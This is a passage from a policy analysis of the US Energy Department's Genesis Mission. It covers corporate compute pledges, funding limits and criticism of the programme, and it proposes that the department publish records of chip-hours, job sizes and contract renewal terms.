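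The government has also required some researchers to partner with companies. Wilkinson reports that large teams needed a private-sector partner to apply for the $293 million in Genesis funding, so a university without one could apply only as a small team. Companies made up 157 of the 342 institutions in the July awards, more than any other group.

Gil says the mission was designed from the start to include the private sector, universities and philanthropies, and points to the consortium's growth. "Everybody can contribute, but there's no doubt we're limited," he told FedScoop. Having 70 organisations in the consortium makes the mission as a whole less dependent on any one of them, but individual projects benefit less because code written for Nvidia's chips may need substantial changes to run well on AMD's or Amazon's.

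Congress could reduce the dependence by paying for more capacity itself. Gil has asked it to, saying the mission is "limited by funding". Both chambers rejected the White House's request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office, and a Senate draft in November would cap Genesis work across three offices at about $468 million. The stated value of the companies' pledges is more than five times that cap. Even if that value is generous, the department would struggle to replace the pledges from that budget.

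Another complaint is that Genesis is growing while other research shrinks. Kovac (2026) reports in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* that White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told Congress in July that overall federal research funding would fall in 2027. On the same day, the White House announced in *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) that more than 15 agencies would contribute awards, data and facilities. Mother Jones argues that Trump is replacing established research institutions with companies that have sought his favour, and notes that he gave the heads of Nvidia and AMD the National Medal of Science at the October summit where the pledges were announced.

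*Trump administration launches $5B AI initiative aimed at advancing science* (Riddle, 2026) reports that Farren Isaacs, a biologist at Yale, learned in January that a federal programme he relied on was ending, and later won Genesis money. He was well placed because his group already developed AI for designing genomes. A biologist whose work had no use for AI would not have had the option of Genesis funding.

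That is evidence that priorities changed, but it does not show that officials moved money from one account to the other. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Gil has rejected reports that his office is diverting research funds to Genesis. Kratsios defends the programme as a way to get the largest return from taxpayer-supported science. Comparing the budgets of the department's research offices before and after each Genesis award would show whether existing programmes paid for the new ones. If they did, scientists who never use the donated chips would bear part of their cost.

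### Records that would show what agreements deliver

The Energy Department could settle much of the dispute by publishing the chip-hours that each Genesis partner delivers every quarter, along with the type of chip and the price used to calculate the stated dollar value. It should list model access and software separately, because a $200 million pledge might include 100 million H100-hours or no computing time at all.

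The size of the largest single job matters as much as the total. If a partner supplied 14 million H100-hours as thousands of small jobs, that would not show whether the partner could support a training run like GPT-4's. The department could test this by asking one partner for 20,000 H100s on one network for a month. At $2 per H100-hour, that would cost about $29 million, roughly 1.2% of the October pledge, and a laboratory could use the time to train one of the scientific models that the executive order calls for. The Genesis Open Models Initiative, listed on the Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025), might provide a suitable project. The department invited applications to it in August.

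The contracts should also state who gets the chips when a cluster is full and how quickly the company must move other jobs. The agreements for Solstice deserve particular attention because using half of that machine for three months could support a training run as large as the biggest known in 2025.

Researchers need the renewal terms to judge how long the capacity will last. These would show whether a partner can withdraw after a year, what it may charge when free credits end, and whether it must replace ageing chips. The case for relying on agreements would be much stronger if the department published records of long reservations with priority and a few large completed jobs. If the records showed mostly tokens, short-lived credits and small jobs, a government that wanted to train its own frontier model would have to buy computing time outright or own the machine.
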